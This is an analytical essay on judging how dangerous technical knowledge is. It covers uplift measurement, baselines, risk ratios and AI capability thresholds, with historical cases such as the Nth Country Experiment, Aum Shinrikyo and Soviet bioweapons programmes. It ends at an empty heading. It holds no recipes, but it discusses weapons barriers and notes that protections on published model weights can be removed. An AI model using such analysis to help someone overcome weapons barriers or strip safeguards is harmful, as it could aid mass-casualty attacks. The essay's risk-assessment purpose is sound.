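# Judging how dangerous technical knowledge is: threat thresholds and the measurement of uplift

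## What do "uplift" and "threat threshold" mean?

Some technical knowledge can help a person make or use a weapon, and some people have to judge, as part of their jobs, how much a given piece of it matters. An editor might receive a paper on how a virus spreads, or a reviewer at an AI company might read a log in which a chatbot answered a question about a toxin at length and fairly well. They can't decide based only on how alarming the subject is, because encyclopedias and university courses cover alarming subjects too, and this rarely leads to harm.

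The reviewer needs to know whether the answer made the person who asked better able to hurt people. That increase in ability is called uplift. A threat threshold is a limit, set in advance, beyond which someone has committed to act. Most of the recent work on these ideas is about AI and biology, but they apply to a leaked manual as much as to a chatbot.

### Uplift is a comparison

Uplift is how much a source of help improves someone's ability to do a task. Marginal uplift counts only the improvement over what the same person could do with the help already available to them. That existing help is the baseline, most often the internet without AI. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* that safety testers have spent too much effort on whether a model ever produces dangerous content, and too little on whether people can do more harm with the model than with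 search engines, published documents and ordinary software.

Those two questions can have opposite answers. A chatbot that recites a textbook chapter perfectly gives no marginal uplift to somebody who has the textbook open, however alarming the transcript looks. But an answer made entirely of public facts can still help a lot. Jonas Sandbrink (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse*, pointed out that a language model can combine many sources, fit the explanation to a beginner and raise points that the user did not know to ask about. So "it was all online anyway" is a claim about the baseline, and evaluators can check it by testing what people can do with only the internet.

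Setting the baseline takes some care. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, compared people who had large language models (LLMs, the systems behind chatbots) with people who had only the internet. They had to steer the internet-only group, their control arm, away from the AI summaries that Google now shows with its search results, because otherwise both groups would have been using AI. Developers also disagree about the baseline's date. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), a brief from an industry body of AI companies, reports that some measure uplift against today's public tools and others against the tools of a fixed past year. If the baseline moves, each new model can seem to add little uplift even as the total keeps growing. A fixed year avoids this problem, but the baseline becomes less like people's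 actual circumstances every year.

A novice is someone with little or no practical training in the field tested, but each study sets its own limit. Zhang and colleagues accepted people with little to no experience of complex biological experiments, including people with science and engineering backgrounds who could program. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) required biology participants to have completed at least one college course in a relevant subject, but not a degree in one. They set no minimum for the nuclear tasks. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) One study can therefore find that novices gained a lot and another that they gained nothing, and both can be correct because they tested different kinds of novices. Gupta and colleagues would have every study state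 beforehand who the actor is, what the baseline is, which attacks are in scope, how graders will score the work and how large an effect will count.

### What text can carry

Explicit knowledge is what people can write down and pass on as text, figures or formulas. Tacit knowledge is know-how that is hard to write down and that people usually gain by practice or by working beside others. *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, by Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, uses cooking as a comparison, since owning an excellent cookbook does not make anyone a great chef.

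A document conveys little besides explicit knowledge, more or less by definition. It is less clear that a chatbot is limited in this way, because the user can describe what went wrong and get a suggestion. Sandbrink expected such exchanges to pass on the unwritten adjustments an expert could put into words if asked, but little muscle memory.

The suggestion may also be wrong. In Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who collected oral histories of Cold War bioweapons programmes, argues that a user who needs the help cannot tell when it is bad. Rodriguez and colleagues re-examined the transcripts of a 2025 laboratory trial and found that the models often gave incorrect advice, so missing tacit knowledge was not the participants' only obstacle. This matters for predicting the next trial, because a better model can fix bad advice but may do much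 less for participants who lack manual skill.

### Doubling what?

Suppose some source of help raises one person's chance of finishing a task from 1% to 2%, and another person's from 40% to 80%. Both chances double, but the first rises by 1 percentage point and the second by 40. Over a thousand attempts each, that makes 10 extra successes for the first person and 400 for the second. The table adds a few more invented cases.

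| Success without help | Success with help | Ratio | Difference (percentage points) | Extra successes per 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 2 | 1 | 10 |
| 40% | 80% | 2 | 40 | 400 |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10 | 0.9 | 9 |
| 50% | 60% | 1.2 | 10 | 100 |
| 0% | 1% | infinite | 1 | 10 |

The case with the largest finite ratio in the table has the fewest extra successes. Ranking the cases by ratio nearly reverses their ranking by difference.

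Vaccaro and colleagues nonetheless recommend the ratio, usually called the risk ratio when it compares success rates, as the main measure. It has no units, so researchers can compare a gain in accuracy with a gain in speed, and a value of 1 means no gain. When nobody succeeds unaided, the ratio becomes infinite, which they treat as a flag that a person who was incapable before has become capable. That flag seems sensible, but an infinite ratio is a poor measure of the gain, since a rise from 0 to 1% and a rise from 0 to 90% both produce it. It also depends heavily on nobody in the control group succeeding, which can happen by chance when the group is small. If one person in ten can do a task, a group of ten will contain nobody who can about a third of the time.

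Readers need the baseline to interpret a published ratio. Zhang and colleagues' headline result is that novices with LLMs were 4.16 times as accurate as novices without them. That could mean a rise from 5% to 21% or from 20% to 83%, which most people would consider very different results. Gupta and colleagues instead report the difference between the groups' average scores.

Differences in percentage points can also mislead, because they can make a large increase in expected harm look small. If the number of attempts and the damage per success stay the same, raising the chance of success from 1% to 2% doubles the expected harm. That increase may be the most important consideration when a single success could kill thousands.

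### More people, or worse harm

Help can make harm more likely by letting more people do what a few could already do. It can also let skilled people do something worse than anyone could do before. Sandbrink's paper, an early statement of this distinction for AI, uses a two-by-two grid based on whether language models and biological design tools are available. Biological design tools are AI systems that learn from biological data and help design proteins or other biological agents. With neither technology, most people have no access to biological agents and only a small number of actors could cause large-scale harm. Language models give more people access to existing capabilities, while design tools increase the maximum harm that people able to use them could cause. With both, more people could cause this greater harm.

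He called these risks largely speculative at the time, and the pairing of each tool with one effect has held up less well than the effects themselves. Richard Moulange of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, expects people to put biology questions to AI agents that will run the design tools for them, according to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*. The same article quotes Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, who worries both that AI may give ability to malicious but otherwise average people and that it may let people with expertise destroy on a larger scale.

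In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) calculate expected harm by multiplying the number of attempts in a year by the chance that an attempt succeeds and the harm from each success. AI's contribution is the difference between that product with AI and without it. This separates wider access, which raises the number of attempts or their chance of success, from a higher ceiling, which raises the harm per success. Their main calculation for cyberattacks, which uses inputs they call illustrative, assumes that AI adds attempts and improves some success rates but leaves the harm per success fixed. It therefore estimates only the effect of wider access.

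We can likewise conclude very little about experts from evidence about beginners. As of 2025, the Frontier Model Forum found that its members all agreed only on the importance of measuring help to low-skilled actors, though several also had thresholds for people with doctorates. Filippa Lentzos, who studies science and international security at King's College London, thinks the emphasis should be on experts. In comments that the Greek news site Enikos relayed in *MI5*, she says the most serious present concern is organisations and states that already have experienced scientists and laboratories, where AI strengthens existing knowledge.

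### Dangerous to whom?

An attacker needs information, but also motive, materials, practical skill, the ability to keep a project organised (usually in secret) and a means of delivery. One person or group seldom has all of these. The United States alone produces nearly 10,000 PhDs a year in the biological and biomedical sciences, as Transformer notes, yet biological attacks remain extremely rare. According to Sandbrink, the difficulty of coordinating large teams in secret held back even the Soviet and Iraqi programmes.

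The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had the intent to kill and managed to make a nerve agent, which it released on the Tokyo subway in 1995. The attack killed 14 people but could have killed hundreds. David Manheim, a researcher whom Transformer interviewed, attributes the lower death toll to delivery, which the group had never properly worked out.

How dangerous a piece of technical knowledge is depends on who receives it and what else they have. The same paragraph of sound advice can teach a student without a laboratory something they cannot use and add nothing to what a state programme already knows, yet it might give a small group with a laboratory and a motive the solution to the one problem it has been unable to solve. The University of Cambridge's *Understanding AI enabled biological threats* lists the relevant factors as the stage of the work, the actors, their existing capabilities and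 their "absorptive capacity", meaning how far they can put help to use. Absorptive capacity is one reason to doubt that the least skilled gain the most. Cassidy Nelson of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience told Hindustan Times that people with an advanced degree in biology might have better chances of uplift.

The other requirements won't necessarily remain a barrier. AI can help with planning and organisation as well as with science, but evaluators have mostly tested its help with science. Because information alone may not get anyone past the practical obstacles, the Frontier Model Forum wants developers to treat a crossed threshold mainly as a reason for further assessment or further safeguards.

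### Drawing the line, and getting it wrong

The thresholds discussed here are mostly capability thresholds, which are stated levels of ability in an AI model at which its developer must apply stronger safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum lists some alternatives. A risk threshold sets an unacceptable likelihood or severity of harm, which is what people care about but is very hard to estimate. A compute threshold sets an amount of processing power used in training, which is easy to measure but only loosely related to danger. An outcome-based threshold describes a scenario, such as an amateur making a weapon with the model's help. Most companies use some version of the test of whether a model "significantly" helps people with limited scientific training, compared with other resources. Nobody has defined "significantly", so applying the test still requires judgment, which can err in either direction.

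One error is to treat a difficult task as easy. Students and scientists with good reasons to ask then lose access to useful help, and effort goes into guarding something that few people could have exploited. The error can also weaken security, because a careless warning can by itself make a laboratory feat seem more achievable. Sandbrink observed that when a feat seems more achievable, more groups may attempt it, and the chance that one succeeds goes up.

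The opposite error is to treat something achievable as impossible, so that nobody builds a safeguard against it. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak warn their own profession, biosecurity, against relying on would-be attackers' lack of laboratory experience. They think that people use "tacit knowledge" for skills that vary widely in difficulty, and so come to imagine a single high barrier. This error can also be hard to undo, because once a developer has published a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), anyone with a copy can remove the protections.

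Vaccaro and colleagues hold that a missed danger does more harm than a false alarm, and for catastrophic weapons it's hard to disagree. If a miss does 100 times as much harm, acting is the better choice once the chance of real danger passes about 1%. Similar reasoning seems to explain why OpenAI, Anthropic and Google added precautions in 2025, when they could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific background towards biological weapons. That is a much weaker claim than finding that the models did help. But this calculation requires defensible estimates of both the chance of danger and the harm from a false alarm. If the imagined disaster is large enough, the same calculation would justify acting on almost anything, including the textbook chapter.

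## When is it fair to say that "anyone could do it"?

People who call a dangerous capability easy usually cite an example and rarely have a success rate. They may say that students do similar work in class, that an amateur once managed it, that someone could improvise it from ordinary materials, or that the theory fits on one page. These examples are often true, but "anyone could do it" is a much bigger claim, and it doesn't specify who "anyone" is, how often they would succeed, or how much of the job "it" covers.

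### What the example leaves out

A teacher chooses a class exercise because it nearly always works, then supplies tested instructions, prepared materials, working equipment and help when something goes wrong. Someone who concludes from the exercise that anyone could make a weapon assumes that it includes the hard part of making one, and that the students would have done as well without the teacher. One way to check the first assumption is to list every stage of making the weapon and mark the ones the class covers. Covering most of them isn't enough, because if nearly everyone can do nine stages out of ten but only one person in twenty can do the tenth, about one person in twenty will finish. The classroom example is much better evidence against the claim that the exercise itself is what stops people.

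When a lone amateur succeeds, almost nobody knows how many others tried and failed, because failed garage projects don't make the news. Suppose 1,000 hobbyists attempt something and each has a 0.5% chance of success. There is about a 99% chance that at least one will succeed, and a journalist can then write a true story about the amateur who did it, even though 199 out of 200 fail. How worrying this is depends on how many people with bad intentions try. With the same odds, the chance that at least one of them succeeds is about 2.5% if five try and about 99% if a thousand do. So it can be true that someone will succeed, and a good reason for alarm, even when it is false that anyone could.

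The amateur may not be much of an amateur, either. Grushkin, Kuiken and Millet (2013), in *Seven Myths and Realities about Do-It-Yourself Biology*, recall that Rob Carlson showed *Wired* readers in 2005 how easily he had built a laboratory in his garage from equipment he bought online. Carlson was a senior researcher who had worked closely with the first synthetic biologists, who try to make living things easier to engineer. He seems to have been fairly typical, since Jefferson, Lentzos and Marris (2014), in *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity*, report that hobbyists who do more sophisticated experiments tend to be trained biologists.

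People who say that someone could improvise a weapon from ordinary materials assume that the improvised version would do the same job as dependably and on the scale required. Improvisation can work. By 2013 hobbyists had developed a $600 kit version of a standard laboratory machine that cost more than $2,000 from a professional supplier. But when a group in Manchester compared its own home-made machine with the kit and a university's commercial model, the members found that the hardest part was a hand technique that none of the machines did for them. The more experienced members said it had taken them weeks to learn.

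Hobbyists can also repeat a failed experiment until it works and ask their friends what went wrong. Someone who works in secret and may get only one attempt needs much better reliability.

The argument from simple theory assumes that understanding is the scarce ingredient. Participants at a workshop that Jefferson and colleagues held in London in 2014 countered it with the example of aeroplanes. Manufacturers build aeroplanes systematically from well-understood parts, but that doesn't mean any member of the public can build one that flies. Before accepting an argument of this kind, an assessor should ask what the hardest ingredient is and whether somebody supplied it. An American weapons laboratory once ran an experiment in which capable people had the open theory and did not have to find the other ingredients.

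### The Nth Country Experiment

France tested its first bomb in 1960 and became the fourth nuclear power. American analysts then began to write about the "Nth country problem", with N standing for however many states might follow. President Kennedy warned in 1963 that there could be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by the 1970s. In the spring of 1964, the Lawrence Radiation Laboratory at Livermore, California, began testing whether a government with limited resources could design a "credible nuclear weapon" without any secret information. Most of what the public knows about the project comes from the National Security Archive (2025), which publishes declassified government records.

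The laboratory gave the job to David Dobson and David Pipkorn, who had recently finished their doctorates in physics. Robert Selden joined them in March 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. They could read only open literature, but they could use the laboratory's computers for calculations. The rules required a weapon that would produce a "militarily significant" explosion, a term nobody defined, and that would noticeably affect a small nation's foreign relations even in small numbers.

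The organisers let the physicists communicate with their supervising committee only in writing, because "raised eyebrows or surprised expressions" from someone who knew the answer might have given them a hint. Keeping a control arm away from AI search summaries serves the same purpose. Some information may still have leaked, since the physicists themselves listed possible security leaks at the laboratory and in the open literature, but the censors removed the details.

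The laboratory expected the project to last a year, but it took nearly three. Dobson and Selden finished their draft report in December 1966, after about three person-years of work, and presented the design for a "hypothetical test" in April 1967. They considered the design credible without a real explosion.

The physicists never had to obtain nuclear material, run a factory or build anything. The exercise assumed that their imaginary country had support laboratories and a production complex, and an imaginary treasury decided which material it could afford. According to an appendix on costs, producing that material would have been the largest expense, requiring a plant that cost tens of millions of dollars and a staff of several hundred. The physicists did some engineering on paper. Although no machine shop tried to use their report, it apparently contained enough detail for one to work from.

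They also started with knowledge that the designers of the first bombs had lacked. General Leslie Groves, who directed the wartime bomb project, said in 1945 that the big secret was "that the thing went off" (quoted in Burr, 2003, *1960s "Nth Country Experiment" Foreshadows Today's Concerns*). Anyone who began after 1945 knew that a bomb was possible. The three physicists could also draw on two decades of research published since the war.

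At one of the briefings that followed, someone asked whether any three physicists could have done it. James Frank, a veteran Livermore weapons designer who edited the project's summary report, suggested not. The laboratory was strict about which physicists it hired and stricter still about recent PhDs, and these three were in the top quarter of American physics PhDs. Their ability suits an experiment about governments, because a government would also pick its best graduates. But it means that the three can't represent everybody, as they do in the popular version of the story, which presents them as inexperienced young men. The experiment also had only one team, and even if four out of five such teams would have failed, a single trial would still have had a one in five chance of success.

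### Did the design work?

The Energy Department partly declassified the summary report in 1995 but withheld its conclusions on whether the design was workable. Most of the evidence that the experiment succeeded therefore came from interviews that Dobson and Selden gave to journalists decades after the experiment. Dobson remembered Frank telling them, after their last presentation at Livermore, that the device would have made "a pretty impressive bang", on the same order of magnitude as the Hiroshima bomb.

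The historian Wellerstein (2012), in *Re-examining the Nth Country Experiment (1967)*, thought this was far too little evidence. He found no one in the uncensored text, except the young physicists, who expected the design to work as planned. In the surviving fragments of an in-house critique, the laboratory's own detailed calculations, made with computer codes that the physicists didn't have, disagreed with two of the physicists' figures, and the critics called confidence in the predicted size of the explosion "unwarranted".

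Wellerstein's broader objection is that a newcomer who works from first principles may produce a good design and still have no good reason to rely on it. The United States and the Soviet Union trusted their weapons because they had checked their equations against thousands of test explosions. He suspected that the experiment's design would have produced a fairly small explosion by military standards, if any, though he called that a hunch. He concluded that citing the experiment as proof that nuclear weapons are easy to design is unwarranted and perhaps misleading.

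The records that the National Security Archive published in January 2025 partly answer him. They include a censored report on the briefings that Dobson and Selden gave to government agencies. In his introduction to the briefing, Frank said that two facts were unclassified: the physicists had used only unclassified sources, and the experiment had succeeded. In another of the records, a State Department notice inviting officials to one of the briefings, Robert Fulton called the design "workable".

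An experienced weapons designer did vouch for the result at the time, which Wellerstein could not have known in 2012. But Frank was speaking for the laboratory that had run the experiment, and he may have meant only that the design met its standard of credibility. Fulton had already attended a briefing and was probably repeating what he heard there. The technical evaluation is still secret. It now seems more likely than not that the device would have exploded with some force, but outsiders cannot tell whether it would have performed as its designers predicted.

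The physicists designed for the needs of a state, so Wellerstein considers the experiment probably useless as evidence about groups with other needs, such as terrorists. Asked after the attacks of September 2001, Selden thought that a terrorist group could develop a nuclear weapon if its members were "really technically savvy and have a lot of resources", two conditions that few groups meet.

### A term paper at Princeton

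In 1976 John Aristotle Phillips, an undergraduate at Princeton, attempted a similar exercise on his own for a physics project. He had read about Ted Taylor, a weapons designer who argued that terrorists could build a crude bomb if they could get the nuclear material. Phillips wanted to prove Taylor right so that the government would guard the material better. The physicist Freeman Dyson supervised him but told him nothing classified. Phillips worked from declassified books and reports, his own derivations and telephone calls to companies. Dyson gave the paper an A and took it out of circulation.

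Phillips described himself as a below-average student and reasoned that "if I could design a bomb, almost any intelligent person could". But he was a physics student at Princeton supervised by Dyson, so he wasn't representative of intelligent people in general. It's also unclear whether he had designed a bomb. Dyson later wrote that the sketch was "far too sketchy" for it to be meaningful to ask whether it would explode. Wellerstein notes that critics also doubted whether anyone could predict how the homemade designs that Phillips and Dimitri Rotow produced in the 1970s would perform.

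The story grew more dramatic as people retold it. According to Time, the paper showed "how easy it would be" for a rogue group to build a bomb, the federal government had to classify it, and Pakistani agents tried to kidnap its author. In more sober accounts, the government never seized the paper, and someone from the Pakistani embassy tried to buy the design. In *Rally 'Round the Cannon*, a column in Princeton's alumni magazine, Lange writes that the public had finally realised there were no nuclear secrets left. He mentions in passing that Phillips had to guess at one part of the design. He also writes that Phillips lacked "only" some nuclear material to be able to blow up a city, but that material was the largest expense in Livermore's imaginary weapons programme.

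| Part of the job | Nth Country physicists | Phillips |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting published theory | Done | Done |
| Working out a design | Done, with a weapons laboratory's computers | Sketched, with one part guessed |
| Expert verdict on the design | "A success", with the details still secret | Too sketchy to judge |
| Getting the nuclear material | Assumed | Not attempted |
| Building and testing a device | Not attempted | Not attempted |

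A sound paper design proves that keeping the theory secret will not stop people as able as its designers. Even a poor one can show how easy the information is to find. Dyson was frightened that a twenty-year-old had collected so much of it so quickly. Taylor and Phillips sensibly concluded that protection had to come mainly from controlling the material. Neither paper design is evidence that people without training in physics could produce one, or that people who can design a weapon can also build it.

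Burr considers access to nuclear material the most significant barrier, but he finds it hard to fault the government for withholding design details, since a lesser barrier can still be worth keeping. Frank, who had announced the experiment's success, recalled the widespread post-war belief that one country could pass another the secret of the bomb "on a few pieces of paper". He thought stolen blueprints might convey some basic facts, but that most technical people would expect understanding to be much harder to transfer.

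### Students and hobbyists in biology

In biology, some of the people who said the work was becoming easy were trying to make it easier. Drew Endy, a founder of synthetic biology, was seeking money and political support for the field when he stressed that probably nobody could control the spread of its tools. Carlson called the "proliferation of skills" inevitable. *Negotiating the dynamics of uncomfortable knowledge* describes how leading synthetic biologists advocated "de-skilling", or reducing the expertise the work requires, while the officials responsible for preventing attacks feared it. Neither group therefore had much reason to dwell on how hard the work still was. According to Jefferson and colleagues, professional researchers in 2014 were still struggling with every stage of the process that amateurs were said to be about to master.

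SecureBio, the biosecurity organisation where Jia and colleagues work, now defends a narrower claim than "anyone could make a biological weapon". It says that basic laboratory competence is within reach of a broad, non-expert audience, so nobody should rely on its absence for safety. As evidence, it cites the roughly 131,500 degrees in the biological and biomedical sciences that the United States awarded in 2022, and the 7,500 students a year, some still in high school, who enter iGEM, a competition in which teams engineer biological systems. Amateurs also work in community laboratories, and teenagers have grown gene-edited bacteria at home.

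The number of biology degrees is strong evidence that a great many people have basic laboratory skills. But graduates have had years of teaching, so the number is poor evidence of what an untrained person could learn alone.

The competition has a similar limitation. The figure of 7,500 counts all the students who enter, whether or not their projects work, and they enter with teachers. Jefferson and colleagues report that senior faculty usually give the teams considerable guidance and that students with a background in biology still do most of the central laboratory work. They cite a study by Balmer and Bulpin in which one student hoped to get some laboratory experience alongside computer modelling, but gave up on the laboratory after a few weeks because the project was too short to learn the basics and then apply them. Cockerton, who followed two teams in 2009, saw experiments fail repeatedly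 and found that standard biological parts often didn't function reliably, though the parts may well have improved since then.

Grushkin and colleagues surveyed hobbyist biologists in early 2013 for the Wilson Center, a research institution in Washington. They received 359 replies, which they estimated represented 8 to 12% of the community. In the previous two years, 45% of respondents had added a gene to bacteria and 13% had synthesised a gene. The researchers concluded that most hobbyists were still learning basic biotechnology and that fears of amateurs releasing a deadly epidemic were unfounded at the time.

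These hobbyists generally had training and other people to work with. Of those who replied, 19% had a doctorate-level degree, 27% a master's degree and 37% a college degree. About 92% worked in group spaces, a category that includes university, company and government laboratories, and only 8% worked exclusively at home. Most favoured openness about their work, so they could ask for help openly, which someone keeping a secret could not do. An assessor who uses them as evidence about a solitary beginner is assuming that the beginner has an education, a shared laboratory and colleagues.

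The survey is less reassuring than it first appears, though. The researchers asked what people had done, and a hobbyist who had never synthesised a gene may not have wanted to. A third of the active participants had joined in the second half of 2012, so the low figures partly reflect how new they were. Jason Bobe, a co-founder of the hobbyists' main website, helped with the questions, and people with something to hide were unlikely to answer them. Grushkin and colleagues also advised policymakers not to project hobbyists' abilities more than five to seven years ahead, and by that standard their findings were out of date by 2020 at the latest. If 45% of a group of hobbyists had already engineered bacteria in 2013, that rather supports Jia and colleagues on basic skills.

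The press predictions that the survey responded to have also fared badly. In 2012 *The Atlantic* imagined a 2016 in which anonymous amateurs made a virus that would target and kill the American president. This did not happen, but that may reflect hobbyists' intentions as much as their abilities.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to about how long the basics take to learn. Olvera argues in *Tacit Knowledge* that finding instructions is not the hard part of making a biological weapon, and that students sometimes need 50 or more attempts to get the most basic technique right. At ten attempts a day, 50 attempts take one working week. The Manchester hobbyists needed weeks, and Jia and colleagues also think that a novice can become competent within weeks. None of these accounts describes a barrier that would hold back a determined person for years.

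The main disagreement is whether basic skills are enough. Jia and colleagues accept that expert judgment, which often takes years of practice and access to a mentor, is a real barrier for novices, but they believe some forms of biological misuse would not need it. Their warning depends mostly on that premise, and counts of graduates, competitors and hobbyists cannot support it, because those people were doing other work. Olvera thinks the dangerous work depends on feel, judgment and years of practice. Even in SecureBio's own follow-up, Rodriguez and colleagues grant that tacit knowledge "goes a long way toward making any biological protocol work". A fair test would give untrained people a harmless proxy task as hard as the dangerous one, have them do all of it without a teacher, and count everyone who fails.

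## When is it fair to say that a capability is out of reach?

The best evidence that instructions are not enough comes from organisations that had good instructions and still could not use them. During the Cold War, an institute in Russia designed an anthrax weapon and sent extensive written protocols and samples to a factory at Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan. The factory needed five years to produce the weapon. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* (2026) explains that the factory's staff could not fill the gaps in their knowledge until a team from the institute came to work beside them. Adapting the process to the plant, its people and the local conditions took three more years of experiments, and the finished weapon differed from the institute's design. The staff who received the protocols for a Soviet smallpox weapon also needed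 its designers to help them in person.

Most failed projects lack several things at once, so it is hard to say which one stopped them. Stepnogorsk had the documents, the samples, a factory and government backing, and it still made little progress until experienced people arrived. Few historical cases separate written knowledge from know-how so well. People use "out of reach" to mean both that a capability would take years and that it would never be achieved. Because the factory eventually succeeded, Stepnogorsk is good evidence that a competent organisation with full instructions can still need years, but no evidence that such an organisation will never succeed.

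### Weak, somatic and communal knowledge

Know-how is sometimes unwritten because nobody has bothered to write it down and sometimes because nobody knows how to. Jia and colleagues distinguish these cases using terms from earlier research.

Weak tacit knowledge is expert judgment that someone could put into words but usually hasn't, or has recorded somewhere hard to find. A mechanic who knows that one model of engine always fails in the same place could tell an apprentice, but may never think to.

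Somatic tacit knowledge is muscle memory and other experience that people carry in their bodies, such as how to ride a bicycle. Trained senses probably belong here too. In *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, an interview on the podcast Hear This Idea, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley gives the example of biologists who remark that their cells look happy but can't explain what a happy cell looks like. People may not know they have this knowledge. Her 2026 article describes scientists who unknowingly do something essential to an experiment and pass the habit on to a colleague at the next bench without either noticing.

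Communal tacit knowledge belongs to a group. A surgical team that has worked together for years can do things that no member could fully explain, and another hospital would not get the team's knowledge by hiring one of its surgeons. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley thinks this knowledge tends to disappear when a team breaks up, because each person keeps only their own part. She adds that some know-how exists in an organisation's habits and division of labour. Jia and colleagues point out that communal knowledge can consist of things people could write down or movements they could practise, so the term mostly describes where the knowledge is held.

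In these terms, Sandbrink expected chatbots to pass on weak tacit knowledge but little somatic knowledge. Their effect on communal knowledge is harder to predict. A chatbot can provide some information on every speciality, which no person can, but a team learns much of what it knows from working on a particular project in a particular place.

### The argument against "de-skilling"

Since the 1980s, analysts have warned that one new technology after another, including DNA synthesis, gene editing and now AI, would let untrained people make biological weapons. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley calls this the "de-skilling" narrative. She objects that it equates access to information and equipment with skill, and that it usually covers only the first stage of the work, designing an agent.

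She argues that a protocol records what worked in one laboratory, with its own equipment, supplies and staff. Someone who follows it elsewhere has to work out which differences matter, which is hard for a beginner. A better chatbot would therefore remove only some of the difficulty, because its user would still have to adapt even correct instructions to a setting the chatbot has no direct information about.

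Expertise in a neighbouring field also carries over less well than outsiders tend to assume. When the Soviet Union set up a weapons facility called Vector in the 1970s, it recruited leading virologists from the local university. According to the Hear This Idea interview, they spent their first five years learning weapons work, even though weapons scientists from another facility were training them. American veterans told Ben Ouagrham-Gormley that it took them about two decades to feel they knew enough. This is strong reason to doubt that a biology degree makes someone a weapons scientist. But these professionals were judged competent by the standards of a state programme, and someone with lower standards might stop learning much sooner.

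Then a group has to make all the stages fit together. Turning an agent into a weapon takes several stages, each of which needs different skills and can fail. If a project has six stages and a team has an 80% chance of getting through each, it will finish about 26% of the time. If the team can try each stage up to three times, and each try is independent of the last, its chance rises to about 95%. The reason a team fails therefore matters a great deal. Retrying helps if the team was unlucky, but a team that lacks a necessary skill will probably fail the same way each time.

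In her article *Barriers to Bioweapons*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2012) attributes much of the difference between programmes to how they organised and managed their people. People in a programme learn when they can talk freely, move between teams and admit mistakes. Secret programmes restrict all of this. In the Soviet programme, the pressure to follow correct procedure even led people to fake results, according to *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3* (Eden, Egert and colleagues, 2016), a collection of reviews of the 2014 book she developed from the article.

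Her interviews also suggest why experts sometimes call the work easy. Soon after the anthrax letters of 2001, she asked a former Soviet weapons scientist whether a terrorist group could make an anthrax weapon, and he said of course it could. She then asked him to take her through the whole process. At each stage he thought of something else the group would have to know or someone else it would have to recruit, and by the end he decided it wasn't so simple. American veterans reacted the same way.

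The second answer is probably better, since he had thought about it for longer. But I would not give it too much weight as a forecast, because almost any job seems harder once someone lists everything it involves. The veterans also knew only how a state had done the work, so they may have listed what their own programmes required.

### Could people forget how to make the bomb?

*Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (MacKenzie and Spinardi, 1995) draws on the history of the bomb and its designers' recollections to conclude that tacit knowledge is crucial to nuclear design. It argues that if all design work stopped and no new generation learned from the old one, nuclear weapons would, in an important though qualified sense, become "uninvented". A country that later wanted one would have to redo some of the inventing rather than simply copy what had been done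 before.

Their summary of this work in The Independent describes how the Manhattan Project's physicists expected the difficulty to lie in producing the nuclear material. Eugene Wigner, a future Nobel laureate, advised Edward Teller not to join the Los Alamos laboratory because designing the bomb would be too easy. Los Alamos eventually employed several thousand people, many of them on engineering tasks that the physicists had underestimated. Wigner was one of the best physicists alive, but his knowledge of the theory misled him about how hard the engineering would be.

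However, people who have to reinvent something may still be able to make it. Los Alamos built the first atomic bomb in a little over two years, without knowing in advance that it would work. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley cites interviews from the 1990s in which American weapons scientists said that it takes five to ten years to turn a civilian physicist into a weapons physicist. But in the Nth Country Experiment, the newcomers at Livermore satisfied at least one veteran designer in under three years. Both can be true if the interviewed scientists meant a colleague they would trust with real weapons, because the newcomers only had to produce a credible design on paper. An estimate of how long it takes to become an expert is hard to use unless it specifies what the expert must be able to do.

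### Why a rich cult failed

Aum Shinrikyo's nerve agent killed people, but its biological programme apparently harmed nobody outside the group. *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and Leighton, 2011) draws on interviews with important members of the cult, some of them on death row. Nobody seems to have questioned them in detail about the biological work before. Bleek describes the findings in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* and discloses that he worked on the study's early stages.

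The cult had about 10,000 members in Japan by 1995 and was willing to spend millions of dollars on unconventional weapons. The head of its biological programme had studied virology at doctoral level, and another senior member was a medical doctor. But the programme worked with bacteria, and its head had no practical experience with them.

The cult's management was worse than its science. Bleek describes a group that had a short attention span, gave technical problems little thought and followed the whims of its leader, Shoko Asahara. It began producing material in bulk without evidence that its earlier work had succeeded. When police arrested three of its leaders in 1990 over a fraudulent land purchase, the cult expected an imminent raid and dismantled its weapons facilities, which the police did not know about. Egert, reviewing Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's book, adds that the group lost know-how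 when security worries forced it to move its operations from Tokyo to Mount Fuji.

Bleek thinks the cult's bungling explains its failure about as well as the inherent difficulty of the work does. He also thinks it would have failed for other reasons even without those mistakes. But because the group never got far enough to test the later obstacles properly, its failure doesn't show how a more careful group would have handled them. Bleek warns against generalising from one very odd organisation, and he expects future groups may be less inept.

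The cult's failure persuaded Asahara that American officials had exaggerated the danger of biological weapons to trick groups like his into wasting their time. Bleek doubts that officials intended this. But Egert cites a more worrying statement from Ayman al-Zawahiri, then al-Qaeda's deputy leader, that his organisation had become interested in such weapons because its enemies kept saying they were simple to make. People who stress the difficulty may therefore discourage some attackers, whether or not they are right. That is a good reason for tact in public, but it also gives people in biosecurity a motive to repeat claims of difficulty, so those claims need careful checking.

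### Is tacit knowledge a reliable barrier?

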